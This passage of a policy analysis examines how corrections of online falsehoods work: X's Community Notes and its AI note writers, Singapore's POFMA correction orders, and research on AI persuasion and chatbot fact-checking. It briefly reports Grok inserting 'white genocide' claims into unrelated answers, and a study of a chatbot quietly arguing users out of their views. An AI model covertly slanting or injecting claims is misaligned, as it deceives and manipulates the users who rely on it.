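In the 2022 to 2024 data, 30.2% of the notes that X displayed later disappeared as more ratings came in. Some probably deserved to. But de la Fuente and colleagues describe an influencer who asked more than 100,000 followers to vote down a note on a claim that Hurricane Milton was "manufactured". Unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note came down. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a coordinated group making up 5% to 20% of raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes it targeted.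 Those results depend on assumptions about how raters behave, and de la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had suppressed notes in practice.

Speed matters most in emergencies, and the system did badly in the one ISD examined most closely. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the United States in autumn 2024, false claims about the disaster relief spread, and some led people to reject help. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about the hurricanes, which together had more than 111 million views. Only five of the posts (10%) had a visible note. The typical wait was 46 hours, though this is a rough figure because it comes from so few posts. The 45 posts without a note are a bigger problem. Half of those had at least one proposed note that never got enough helpful ratings. In a similar sample of false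 claims about the gunman who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, just over 20% of posts had notes.

Low coverage and long delays compound each other. In the data from Chuai and colleagues, 36,082 of the 237,180 posts got a visible note, and a note prevented about 430 reposts on average. If that average holds for all the posts with notes, notes prevented about 15.5 million reposts, or 3% to 4% of the reposts all 237,180 posts would have had without notes. Some of the posts without notes were probably accurate, so the share prevented among reposts of misleading posts would be somewhat higher.

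The first study of the roll-out of Community Notes, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), compared tweets from before and after X made notes visible, first in the United States and then worldwide. It found no evidence that the change reduced retweets or likes on misleading tweets. A small effect would have been easy to miss, and the study had only each tweet's final totals, so it couldn't show whether sharing slowed when a note appeared. The system was also slower then. In the American phase, contributors took about three days on average to write a note, which others then had to rate.

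### How long Singapore's ministers take

Singapore doesn't appear to publish an average delay for its correction orders. But official statements and news reports often give the dates of both the falsehood and the order, which is enough to work out the delay in those cases. The table lists eleven cases, from quickest to slowest.

| Case | Falsehood published | Correction ordered | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
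| Woodlands station closure | 28 January 2020 | 28 January 2020 | 0 |
| Coronavirus death, HardwareZone forum | 26 January 2020 | 27 January 2020 | 1 |
| Asia Sentinel article | 24 May 2023 | 26 May 2023 | 2 |
| States Times Review post about an arrest | 23 November 2019 | 28 November 2019 | 5 |
| Order of 1 September 2025 | 27 August 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 5 |
| Lawyers for Liberty statement on executions | 16 January 2020 | 22 January 2020 | 6 |
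| Bloomberg article on luxury houses | 12 December 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 11 |
| Order of 25 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 11 |
| Brad Bowyer's post on state investment companies | 13 November 2019 | 25 November 2019 | 12 |
| The Online Citizen | 9 March 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 14 |
| East Asia Forum article | 18 August 2023 | 13 September 2023 | 26 |

The median delay is six days. Professional fact-checkers may be a little faster, since Laprevotte cites a median of four days from a false narrative's first appearance to its fact-check during the 2022 American midterms.

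Ministers responded fastest to the two claims that would have become outdated soonest. These rumours, about whether trains were stopping at Woodlands and whether anyone had died of the coronavirus, were easy for the government to check and could have caused panic. Ministers took longest to respond to an academic's article about Singapore's politics, which mixed facts with interpretation and would have been harder to answer. These priorities are reasonable, and they mean the median understates how well the law handles a simple emergency.

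The sample is small and far from random. These are well-known cases with clear dates, and they may have taken longer to correct than routine ones because they were more contentious. Leaving out any single case moves the median to between 5.5 and 8.5 days, so the median is only a rough estimate. The table also excludes falsehoods that ministers never corrected.

The dates also go only as far as the correction order, and readers see no correction until someone posts the notice. The person who wrote the States Times Review post refused to comply, so the government turned to Facebook, which posted a notice on 30 November, a week after the original post.

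Judging by evidence from X, most of these corrections came too late to have much effect on sharing. Eight of the eleven orders took five days or more, and notes that appeared on X after 47 hours reduced total reposts by only 0.1%. This comparison is too harsh, because several of the falsehoods were in articles, which people keep finding and citing for longer than tweets. A claim about how Singapore carries out executions can also resurface with each new case, so a late correction can still help later readers.

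A late POFMA correction can still reach people who saw the falsehood early if the minister has the platform notify them, as with Sammy Obeid's posts. By then, though, they have believed it for days and perhaps repeated it.

AI-made variants make the delay worse because the wait for a correction starts over with each new version. X automatically attaches an existing note to other posts with the same image or link, which almost eliminates the delay for exact copies. But like Singapore's orders to platforms, this doesn't help with variants.

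## Can corrections reach people whose falsehoods were tailored to them?

Corrections will often miss these people, mainly because nobody else sees the falsehood, so officials have nothing to check and there is no public post to carry a notice. Tailoring itself seems to add little persuasive power. In the largest experiment so far, giving an AI personal details about the people it was arguing with made it less than half a percentage point more persuasive.

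"Personalisation" can mean targeting, where a campaign picks a ready-made message for each group. It can mean writing a separate message for one person based on what the sender knows about her. It can also mean a conversation in which the persuader answers her objections.

### How much tailoring adds

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin and colleagues (2023) used earlier results to predict which message would work best on which kind of person. On average, targeting beat the alternatives by 70% or more, but mostly on an immigration reform. It made little difference on a basic income, the other policy they tested. Sorting people by several characteristics worked no better than sorting them by one.

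In the most direct test, messages tailored to individual readers did no better than generic ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, sometimes using the reader's demographic and political details. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that could easily be chance. However, according to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), messages matched to a reader's personality or values can do better than generic ones, although large studies find that personal data adds little to a strong generic prompt.

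The best-known evidence that personal data makes persuasion more effective comes from a debate experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's demographic details. When GPT-4 had those details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people. The plausible range was wide, from 26% to 161%.

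That result compares an AI that had personal details with a human, so it doesn't show what the details added. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), tested GPT-4 with and without them. Compared with a human opponent, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3% without the details, which could be chance, and by 81.7% with them. These figures imply that the details improved GPT-4's odds by about half, but each condition had only about 150 debates.

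A far larger experiment found a much smaller effect from personalisation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. Other models were trained on earlier participants' opinions and demographic details, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, about a twentieth of that, and no version added more than one point.

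This experiment is probably the better guide, because it is much larger and compares a personalised AI with an otherwise similar one, but it has limits. Even the generic chatbots could respond to what people typed, which is a kind of tailoring. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of personal details. The experiment also measured opinions about policy, whereas tailoring can make a rumour more relevant to someone without making it much more credible. For example, a false report of a station closure matters more to a commuter if it names his own station.

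### What conversation adds

Conversation adds much more to an AI's persuasiveness than personal data does. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message from the same AI instead of talking to it. Talking was 41% more persuasive than reading for GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

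The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with facts or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the strongest models less accurate. Fact-checkers and an AI with web access rated 81% of 466,769 claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model focused on information and 78% when it used other strategies.

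Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the change of opinion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but not more persuasive. Persuasion increased with the total number of claims, true or false. So even a perfect correction of the six or seven false claims might leave most of the change in place, much as fact-checks of politicians barely changed people's feelings about them.

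People can't easily match this volume of argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and were paid to prepare. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A POFMA notice is usually shorter than one of the AI's replies, so it could answer only a fraction of what the AI had just told a reader.

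### Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Experiments like these pay people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's own view of a universal basic income whenever the topic fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

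| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in a hypothetical vote |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The quiet campaign failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. The subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and prompts to encourage talk about the economy. The brief mentions people did see also had little effect. People whose usual conversations offered more chances to bring it up saw more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded. Some people also noticed, and the group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

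The researchers chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, so opinions on a more contentious topic would probably have shifted even less. But they told the chatbot to be restrained and didn't require its arguments to be false. A company willing to mislead people, or to train a model for persuasion, might shift opinions more.

If these results hold, a chatbot company that secretly slanted its product would change few minds, so it would matter less that no correction reached its users. Bots that start the conversation are a greater concern. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. It isn't clear how many people would keep talking to these bots without being paid.

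### What a correction needs

Suppose software sends a thousand flat owners in Singapore a different false claim each. One man reads that the government will demolish his block for a new rail line, and a woman whose mother is ill reads that a hospital subsidy will end in March.

A ministry could refute the rail story in an afternoon, but that would help only one man. Neither message is a public post, so a platform has no obvious place to put a notice, and other users can't write a Community Note. The man's neighbours can't contradict the story because they have never heard it. Officials would learn of the message only if he showed it to someone. People who believe a message have less reason to report it, so reports will come disproportionately from people who don't need a correction.

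Tailoring is less of an obstacle when every message makes the same false claim. If a thousand messages said that a hospital subsidy was ending, each with a different sad story, one public statement could answer them all. The recipients would still have to see the statement, and it might feel remote compared with a message that mentioned their own mother.

Chatbots are easier to inspect than private messages. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't persuade anyone without its arguments appearing in its answers, so auditors could regularly send it the same questions and watch for changes. This should catch a slant in the answers everyone gets, but it could miss one that appears only when the chatbot remembers a particular user.

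### Private chats

Singapore's government has always meant POFMA to cover private messaging. When parliament debated the bill, Edwin Tong, then senior minister of state for law, said that ministers could use directions against "both open and closed platforms", according to Mothership's *Fake news law will also apply to closed platforms like WhatsApp & Telegram* (2019). The Act counts messaging services as internet intermediaries, and it can apply to a message sent to just one person. Oddly, sending a harmful falsehood by SMS can be a crime under the Act, but the sections on corrections apply only to statements made over the internet, according to Singapore Statutes Online.

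A correction direction to the speaker suits a group chat fairly well. The minister can specify who must receive the notice, so a man who posts a rumour to 200 neighbours can be told to post the correction to the same 200. This works only if officials know who he is and he complies.

A targeted correction direction to the platform fits less well. The POFMA Office describes it as an order to notify all users who accessed the falsehood, but section 21 of the Act, reproduced in LawPlayer's *Targeted Correction Direction*, is narrower. Any platform can be ordered to notify people who open the material after a set time. Only platforms on an official list can be ordered to notify people the platform "knows" saw it earlier, or to put notices on identical copies.

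There are separate lists for other orders. This table shows the position in Singapore Statutes Online's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Regulations 2019* (2019), including amendments up to April 2024:

| Service | Notify earlier viewers | Carry a general correction | Shut out fake or bot-run accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, LinkedIn, HardwareZone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
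| Google Search, Baidu | Yes | Yes | No |
| YouTube, WeChat | Yes | No | Yes |
| WhatsApp, Messenger | No | No | Yes |
| Telegram | No | No | No |

Corrections may not reach most of the audience in a private WhatsApp chat, for legal as well as practical reasons. Recipients usually read a message within hours, long before a minister could act, and the power to notify earlier viewers doesn't extend to WhatsApp. The government could extend it by amending the regulations, but WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in the chat can read them, and the company can't tell who received a given rumour. WhatsApp could appeal on the ground that compliance is technically impossible, and a court judging whether it had a reasonable excuse for not complying would have to consider the available technology and the cost.

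People who saw a public post are much easier to reach. In October 2021, the Ministry of Home Affairs had Twitter alert users who had seen one of Jolovan Wham's tweets. The tweet had a single address, and Twitter could know which accounts had viewed it.

Two other powers could reach private chats without anyone reading them. A general correction direction can require Singtel, StarHub and M1, the phone companies on the official list, to send a notice to all their customers. That would reach WhatsApp users, but also many people who had never heard the rumour, so it makes sense for a false flood warning but not for a thousand different stories. The other power, the account restriction direction, covers WhatsApp and Messenger. It seems well suited to an AI that chats with voters, since the Act counts a program that runs automated tasks as a bot. It would end the conversations but would not correct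 what the bot had already told people.

### A chatbot's answer

A targeted correction direction probably doesn't apply to a chatbot's answer. The Act defines an internet intermediary as a service that gives people access to material "originating from third parties", sends it to them or indexes it for search. Singapore Statutes Online lists social networks, search engines and messaging apps as examples. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so the company looks more like the speaker. This is less clear if the chatbot repeats what it found on a website.

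Treating the company as the speaker would make correction easier. The minister could issue an ordinary correction direction, which can also cover "substantially similar" statements, so rewording the false statement wouldn't avoid the direction. A company that stores its users' conversations could search them for the people who received the false answer, which WhatsApp can't do.

The company might object that the user produced the statement by asking for it, or that it only supplies computing power, which the Act exempts. Neither argument appears to have been tested in court. The power also covers only statements communicated online. When someone runs a freely downloadable model on his own laptop, no company supplies the answers and nobody communicates them online.

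Officials would still have to find the false answer. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed because the claims were out of place. A false claim about a hospital subsidy would attract much less attention in an answer to a question about hospital subsidies.

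### A thousand versions of one advertisement

Tailored advertising is the easiest of these cases to correct if officials can identify the advertiser. Suppose a campaign falsely advertises that a new charge is coming, and software writes a thousand versions for taxi drivers, pensioners and young parents. A single correction direction could require the advertiser to put a notice beside every substantially similar version. Versions that name different amounts would probably count as similar, but one that invents a pension cut instead would not.

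An order to the platform would be much weaker. It would cover only identical copies, and the regulations require each direction to state where the falsehood appears, so officials would have to find and list a thousand adverts, most of which only their chosen audiences could see. But advertising platforms keep good records of who saw what, so once officials had found a version, the platform could probably notify everyone who saw it.

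Tailored versions of a falsehood may be easier to find when they are political adverts. The POFMA Office's *List of prescribed intermediaries* shows that a code of practice on the transparency of online political advertisements covers Google, Meta, X and WeChat, among others. But a foreign operation has little reason to declare that its adverts are political, or to use its own name.

### Mandarin videos and English corrections

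Corrections already miss some audiences because of language. The falsehoods in the AI-made videos about Singapore's leaders were in Mandarin. Benjamin Ang of RSIS argues that most of the experts who watch for hostile campaigns work mainly in English, and that platforms' automated filters are worse at catching slang and cultural references in other languages. In the 2020 census, slightly more than half of Singapore's residents mostly spoke a language other than English at home.

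Ang worries most that someone who has watched an exciting video in Mandarin may never see an official press release in English. If she does see it, the video's makers can describe it as an attempt by the English-speaking elite to suppress a truth that only Mandarin speakers are brave enough to hear. Choosing a video's language is a crude form of targeting, but it can keep a correction from reaching or persuading an audience without the use of any personal data.

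Ang's commentary doesn't give figures for how many viewers missed the corrections. Some could have seen them, since Lianhe Zaobao carried the government's statement and many Mandarin speakers in Singapore also read English. But viewers who rely on YouTube for news in Mandarin may not read Lianhe Zaobao. Hamzah reported that the blocked posts about Singapore's Indian community were also mostly in Chinese, and probably started on a platform based in China before spreading to other sites.

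The language of a notice is easier to fix than encryption. A minister could require a notice in spoken Mandarin at the start of a Mandarin video. The Act doesn't require this, and its rule that a platform's notice must be "easily perceived" doesn't mention language. An English notice under a Mandarin video might comply, though a minister could argue that those viewers can't easily read it.

Translation wouldn't help with falsehoods that officials never find. It also wouldn't let them show one general notice to all Mandarin viewers on the platforms that matter most, because the list for general corrections includes Baidu, a Chinese search engine, but not YouTube or WeChat.

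Ang recommends monitoring in all four official languages, using AI models developed in Asia to flag suspicious content early, and recruiting trusted people in each community to answer falsehoods on the platforms where they circulate, including WhatsApp, WeChat and Telegram. Someone already in a closed Mandarin-speaking WhatsApp group can read a rumour when it arrives and reply in Mandarin a minute later, an advantage that neither a ministry nor a platform has. The government can encourage people to do this, but it can't require a volunteer to be in the group where a rumour spreads.

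## Can AI write the corrections?

AI can already write corrections that people with different politics accept, and software now drafts about half of the Community Notes that X's readers see. But people still have to decide which drafts appear, and too few people do it.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025, according to Miller and colleagues. Outside developers can build these writers. A new writer must submit 50 practice notes, and X checks, among other things, that nearly all the links work and that the notes answer the post's claims without adding opinions. X then sets a daily quota based on the writer's success rate, which is the share of its notes that X publishes minus the share that raters reject. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

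### How the largest AI writer works

The team that runs Community Notes also built the program's largest AI writer, the Community Writer. It works from lists of posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by showing doubt less directly, such as by asking Grok whether a post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each with several note requests. The longest has about 24,000 a day, each with at least one sign of doubt. Posts reach the longest list at a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours for the shortest.

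A model estimates how likely each post is to get a published note, based on its content, its author's record and the attention it is getting, and the software drops the least likely posts. Two versions of Grok, one trained on past Community Notes, then search the web and X and draft up to three notes each. Either version may write nothing if the post isn't misleading or the evidence is too weak. Other models filter out some drafts, partly by comparing them with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed. If the post has a picture or video, another model compares screenshots of it with screenshots of the cited sources.

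Volunteers rate the surviving notes under the same scoring rules as notes written by people. The software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings, so that raters don't waste time on them.

Most of the notes the software drafts never appear. In June 2026 the longest list contained about 683,000 posts. The software kept 117,000 of them as prospects, drafted notes for 77,000 and submitted notes on 9,000. Raters approved notes on 946, or about one in 80 of the posts for which it had drafted notes.

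### Why the evaluations disagree

Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X published in June 2026. Two outside evaluations found more mixed results. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) compared all the AI writers with all the human ones over seven months.

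| Evaluation | Period | How often X published the notes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | June 2026 | The Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and wrote 52% of published ones | It proposed a note first on 60% of the posts where another writer also did |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | AI 13.1%, human 18.0% | On posts with both kinds, 66% of human notes came before the AI's |
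| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | AI 18.0%, human 8.9% | Median time from note to verdict: AI 6.0 hours, human 6.3 |

All of these authors have some stake in their findings. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, and were evaluating their own product. Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also tested an AI writer they had built, and have published research with members of X's team. Purnell wrote for the R Street Institute, a think tank. Evidence that a voluntary system works well supports his study's recommendation that American lawmakers avoid European-style rules on content and keep Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

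The results differ mainly because the studies compared AI notes with different sets of human notes. Purnell counted all human notes, including careless ones and those on obscure posts, while quotas and filters held back the weakest AI notes. Li and Bakker compared notes on posts that users had already flagged, where X published human notes at about twice the rate Purnell found for human notes overall.

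Li and Bakker's AI writer was also at a disadvantage because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note at once. Its notes therefore collected a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. Under X's formula, a note with an adjusted average rating of 0.5 scores about 0.35 with 22 ratings, which is too low for publication, but about 0.43 with 51 ratings, which is high enough.

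To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18, though the difference in how many would have been published was not statistically significant. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and the human one 13.2%. The AI notes were probably a little better.

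The advantage also depended on the rater's politics. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

Purnell found that AI and human notes took equally long to get a verdict, but measured only from when the note was written. AI could still gain or lose time before that. The Community Writer now gains some, because it works from longer lists that receive posts sooner. If a post takes three hours to reach the longest list and its note takes six more to get a verdict, the total is roughly nine hours. That would be about half the median delay in the 2022 to 2024 data, but still far too slow for a post that gets half of its first-day views in 80 minutes.

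Miller and colleagues also report that X published 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it allowed AI writers. This before-and-after figure covers all writers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and X made other changes too. Laprevotte notes that in November 2025 it added a second scoring model, which publishes notes with fewer ratings.

Some of the increase is surely due to AI, though. Purnell found that the number of human notes stayed roughly stable as AI notes multiplied, so AI was adding to the human notes rather than replacing them. In June 2026, no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with a published note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Some of them might otherwise have written their own.

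The other concern is that so few writers produce these corrections. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. A month later the Community Writer, the platform's own software, wrote more than half by itself. The volunteers' ratings are the main check on it.

### Too few people to rate the notes

As the number of AI writers has grown, ratings per note have fallen. However, Purnell calculates that it took 304 ratings to get one AI note published, compared with 908 for a human note, partly because people write so many notes that fail.

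Even so, the supply of volunteer ratings limits how much better drafting can help. In Purnell's data, volunteers gave about 33.6 million ratings in seven months, and X published about 40,800 notes. If every rating had gone to notes that used ratings as efficiently as the AI's, X would have published about 110,000, or 2.7 times as many. That estimate is optimistic because volunteers rate the posts they happen to see and care about, and can't simply be redirected to other notes.

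X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" on some posts, and volunteers rate each draft and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. The suggestions made the notes better, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X published only 1.8% of the collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% by people alone.

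The main problem was again a lack of raters. The median collaborative note had five, half of what a note needs in practice. Each revision also starts with no ratings, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The notes were still useful in that about three-quarters of the posts they covered had no other proposed note.

Software could also do the rating, an option Purnell discusses. But Community Notes gets its authority from agreement between people who usually disagree, and it isn't obvious that agreement between two models would persuade anyone.

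### Publishing by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed instead to get more out of the ratings that notes already have. Under his rule, X would publish a note if the evidence for it were at least as strong as the evidence for notes X had published before.

The rule summarises each note with eight numbers, four for each political side: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters from the far end of that side. A new note must do at least as well as five published notes on all eight, and no rejected note may have done at least as well as the new one on all eight. The new note also needs support equal to at least about eight typical ratings, and it must still pass if one additional strongly opposed person rates it.

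Suppose a note on the Woodlands rumour has strong support from 12 people on both sides. X's formula might hide it simply because 12 is a small number. The new rule would publish it if X had already published five notes with no more support and no less opposition. "Precedent" has a looser meaning here than in a court, because the rule compares only ratings and the five earlier notes could be about vaccines or football.

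Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published, raising the share of notes published from 10.7% to 14.9%. On notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. The average is higher because X sometimes takes days to publish a note.

The extra notes were slightly worse. X shows some notes to randomly chosen users, whose ratings are less affected by an interest in the topic. Among those who gave a clear verdict, 85.8% found the extra notes helpful, compared with 90.8% for all the notes X published. The rule would also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes published, but harder for a single account to block them. In Laprevotte's simulations, five coordinated accounts got 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, up from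 4.0%, while one established account could suppress 5.6% of its targets, down from 24.4%.

This is a decent result for a change that needs no new volunteers, though a replay can't show how people would have behaved if the extra notes had appeared. The change still leaves about 85% of notes unpublished, and a typical gain of an hour is small compared with the hours a note already takes.

### Corrections in conversation

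A chatbot can also correct people individually by answering each person's reasons for believing something. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and the evidence that convinced them, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo replied with counterarguments to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

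The effect lasted two months, whereas ordinary fact-checks usually lose half or more of their effect within two weeks. The counterevidence in the chatbot's replies seems to explain this, since the effect disappeared in follow-up work when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) applied the method to theories about events that were still developing, which is closer to the situation a ministry faces.

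Conversations like these could answer the tailored falsehoods that a single public notice can't. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that chatbots were as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it.

People also have to start the conversation. The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and someone who trusts a rumour has little reason to check it. Many X users do ask Grok about posts, though. In a sample of 24,439 such posts, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, according to *Fact-check?*. A chatbot can therefore confirm true posts as well as correct false ones, whereas X lets its AI note writers write only on posts they classify as misleading.

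These conversations don't seem to teach people to spot falsehoods on their own. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, had 67 people judge news items with and without a chatbot in three sessions over four weeks. With the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. When they judged new items without help right afterwards, they did 15.3 points worse in the last session than in the first.

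Rani and colleagues warn that AI may weaken people's ability to detect falsehoods on their own, but the evidence for that is weak. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, fell only 6.8 points over the month, which could easily be chance. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the decline. It does support the more modest conclusion that a month of these conversations left people no better at judging news without AI.

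### When the AI is wrong

Rani and colleagues removed six of their original 55 news items because the chatbot had misjudged them. Outside an experiment, nobody can remove the items a chatbot misjudges, and people tend to believe its mistakes.

He and colleagues measured this with chatbots that had web search and instructions to consult fact-checking sites. Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a 5-point scale before and after asking a chatbot. Trust in a true headline rose by about one point when the chatbot called it true and fell by about one point when the chatbot called it false. Calling a false headline true did less harm, raising trust by 0.27 to 0.45 points. The chatbots judged between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly.

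He and colleagues also gave the chatbots political leanings by restricting their news sources and telling them to adopt a left-wing or right-wing outlook. Most participants noticed, but it made little difference. The chatbot's perceived politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were uncomfortable for the reader, where trust rose less if the reader also saw the chatbot as politically distant. It had no effect for false headlines. This suggests that an honest fact-checker can still work despite an unpopular reputation, but also that people may believe a deliberately slanted one even if they oppose its politics.

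Errors in AI-written drafts have already spread beyond Community Notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft that wrongly dated a news clip of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. Another AI draft was written as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in January 2021. Raters did not approve that one either.

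AI writers also correct things that need no correction. In Li and Bakker's data, 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes included the complaint that the note wasn't needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes. Their AI writer often took jokes and opinions literally. It also wasn't much better than people on posts about AI-generated content, where help would be most useful here. It did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful.

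### What stays slow in a ministry

Drafting was never the main cause of delay under POFMA. The Ministry of Transport corrected the Woodlands rumour on the day it appeared, without AI.

AI could still improve the notices. It could replace a bare verdict with an explanation of what happened, translate it into all four official languages within minutes, and search for reworded copies of the claim. These changes might do more to make each correction effective than to increase the number of falsehoods corrected.

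Finding the facts would still be slow for new local rumours, because AI note writers mostly look things up and rely heavily on work that people have already published, such as reports from Reuters and the BBC. On the morning of the Woodlands rumour, there was probably nothing to look up, and somebody had to ask the station.

The minister also still has to decide whether a statement is false and whether correcting it is in the public interest. X can divide the judging among many thousands of volunteers, while a ministry has a few officials. If software gave one official 500 drafts a day, the most that X allows a single AI writer, he would need more than eight hours to spend one minute on each, which is hardly enough time to judge it.

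Mistakes in mandated corrections would also do more harm than mistakes on X. A speaker must normally display a mandated notice while contesting it, even if the notice is wrong, whereas a bad draft on X usually stays hidden.

A fairly accurate system could still produce mostly mistaken drafts. Suppose software scans 1,000 ordinary posts, 50 of which are false, and it catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It would draft 45 corrections of false posts and 95 of true ones, so about two-thirds of the drafts would be wrong. Drafting corrections only for posts that people have already questioned, as X's AI writers do, would lower that share, but an official would still have to find the remaining mistakes.

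## How much false belief would a mandated correction remove?

A correction notice on a post might remove about 5% of the false belief that the claim causes, or about 17% if the platform also notified half of the people who had already seen it. Most falsehoods never get a correction. If one in ten did, notices on posts would remove about 0.5% of the false belief from all falsehoods. These are rough calculations, and several inputs are guesses.

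The formula multiplies the five quantities together, with delay and reach combined inside the brackets:

share removed = c × [s × r + (1 − s) × w] × e × d

Coverage is c, and s is the share of views that come before the correction, which rises with delay. A share r of those earlier viewers later see the correction, and a share w of the people who arrive after it notice it. The belief effect, e, is the share of the false belief that a correction removes when someone reads it, and d is the durability of that effect.

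Suppose 1,000 people see a false story that a hospital subsidy is ending, 800 of them before the correction is attached and 200 after. If 90% of the later viewers notice the correction, it reaches 180 people. It halves their false belief, which is equivalent to fully persuading 90 of them, and 60% of that effect lasts. The lasting effect is therefore equivalent to fully persuading 54 of the 1,000 viewers, or 5.4%.

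If the platform also notifies 400 of the 800 earlier viewers, the correction reaches 580 people instead of 180:

| Case | Calculation | Share of false belief removed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on the post, and half of earlier viewers notified | 1 × [0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9] × 0.5 × 0.6 | 17.4% |
| Notice on the post only | 1 × [0 + 0.2 × 0.9] × 0.5 × 0.6 | 5.4% |
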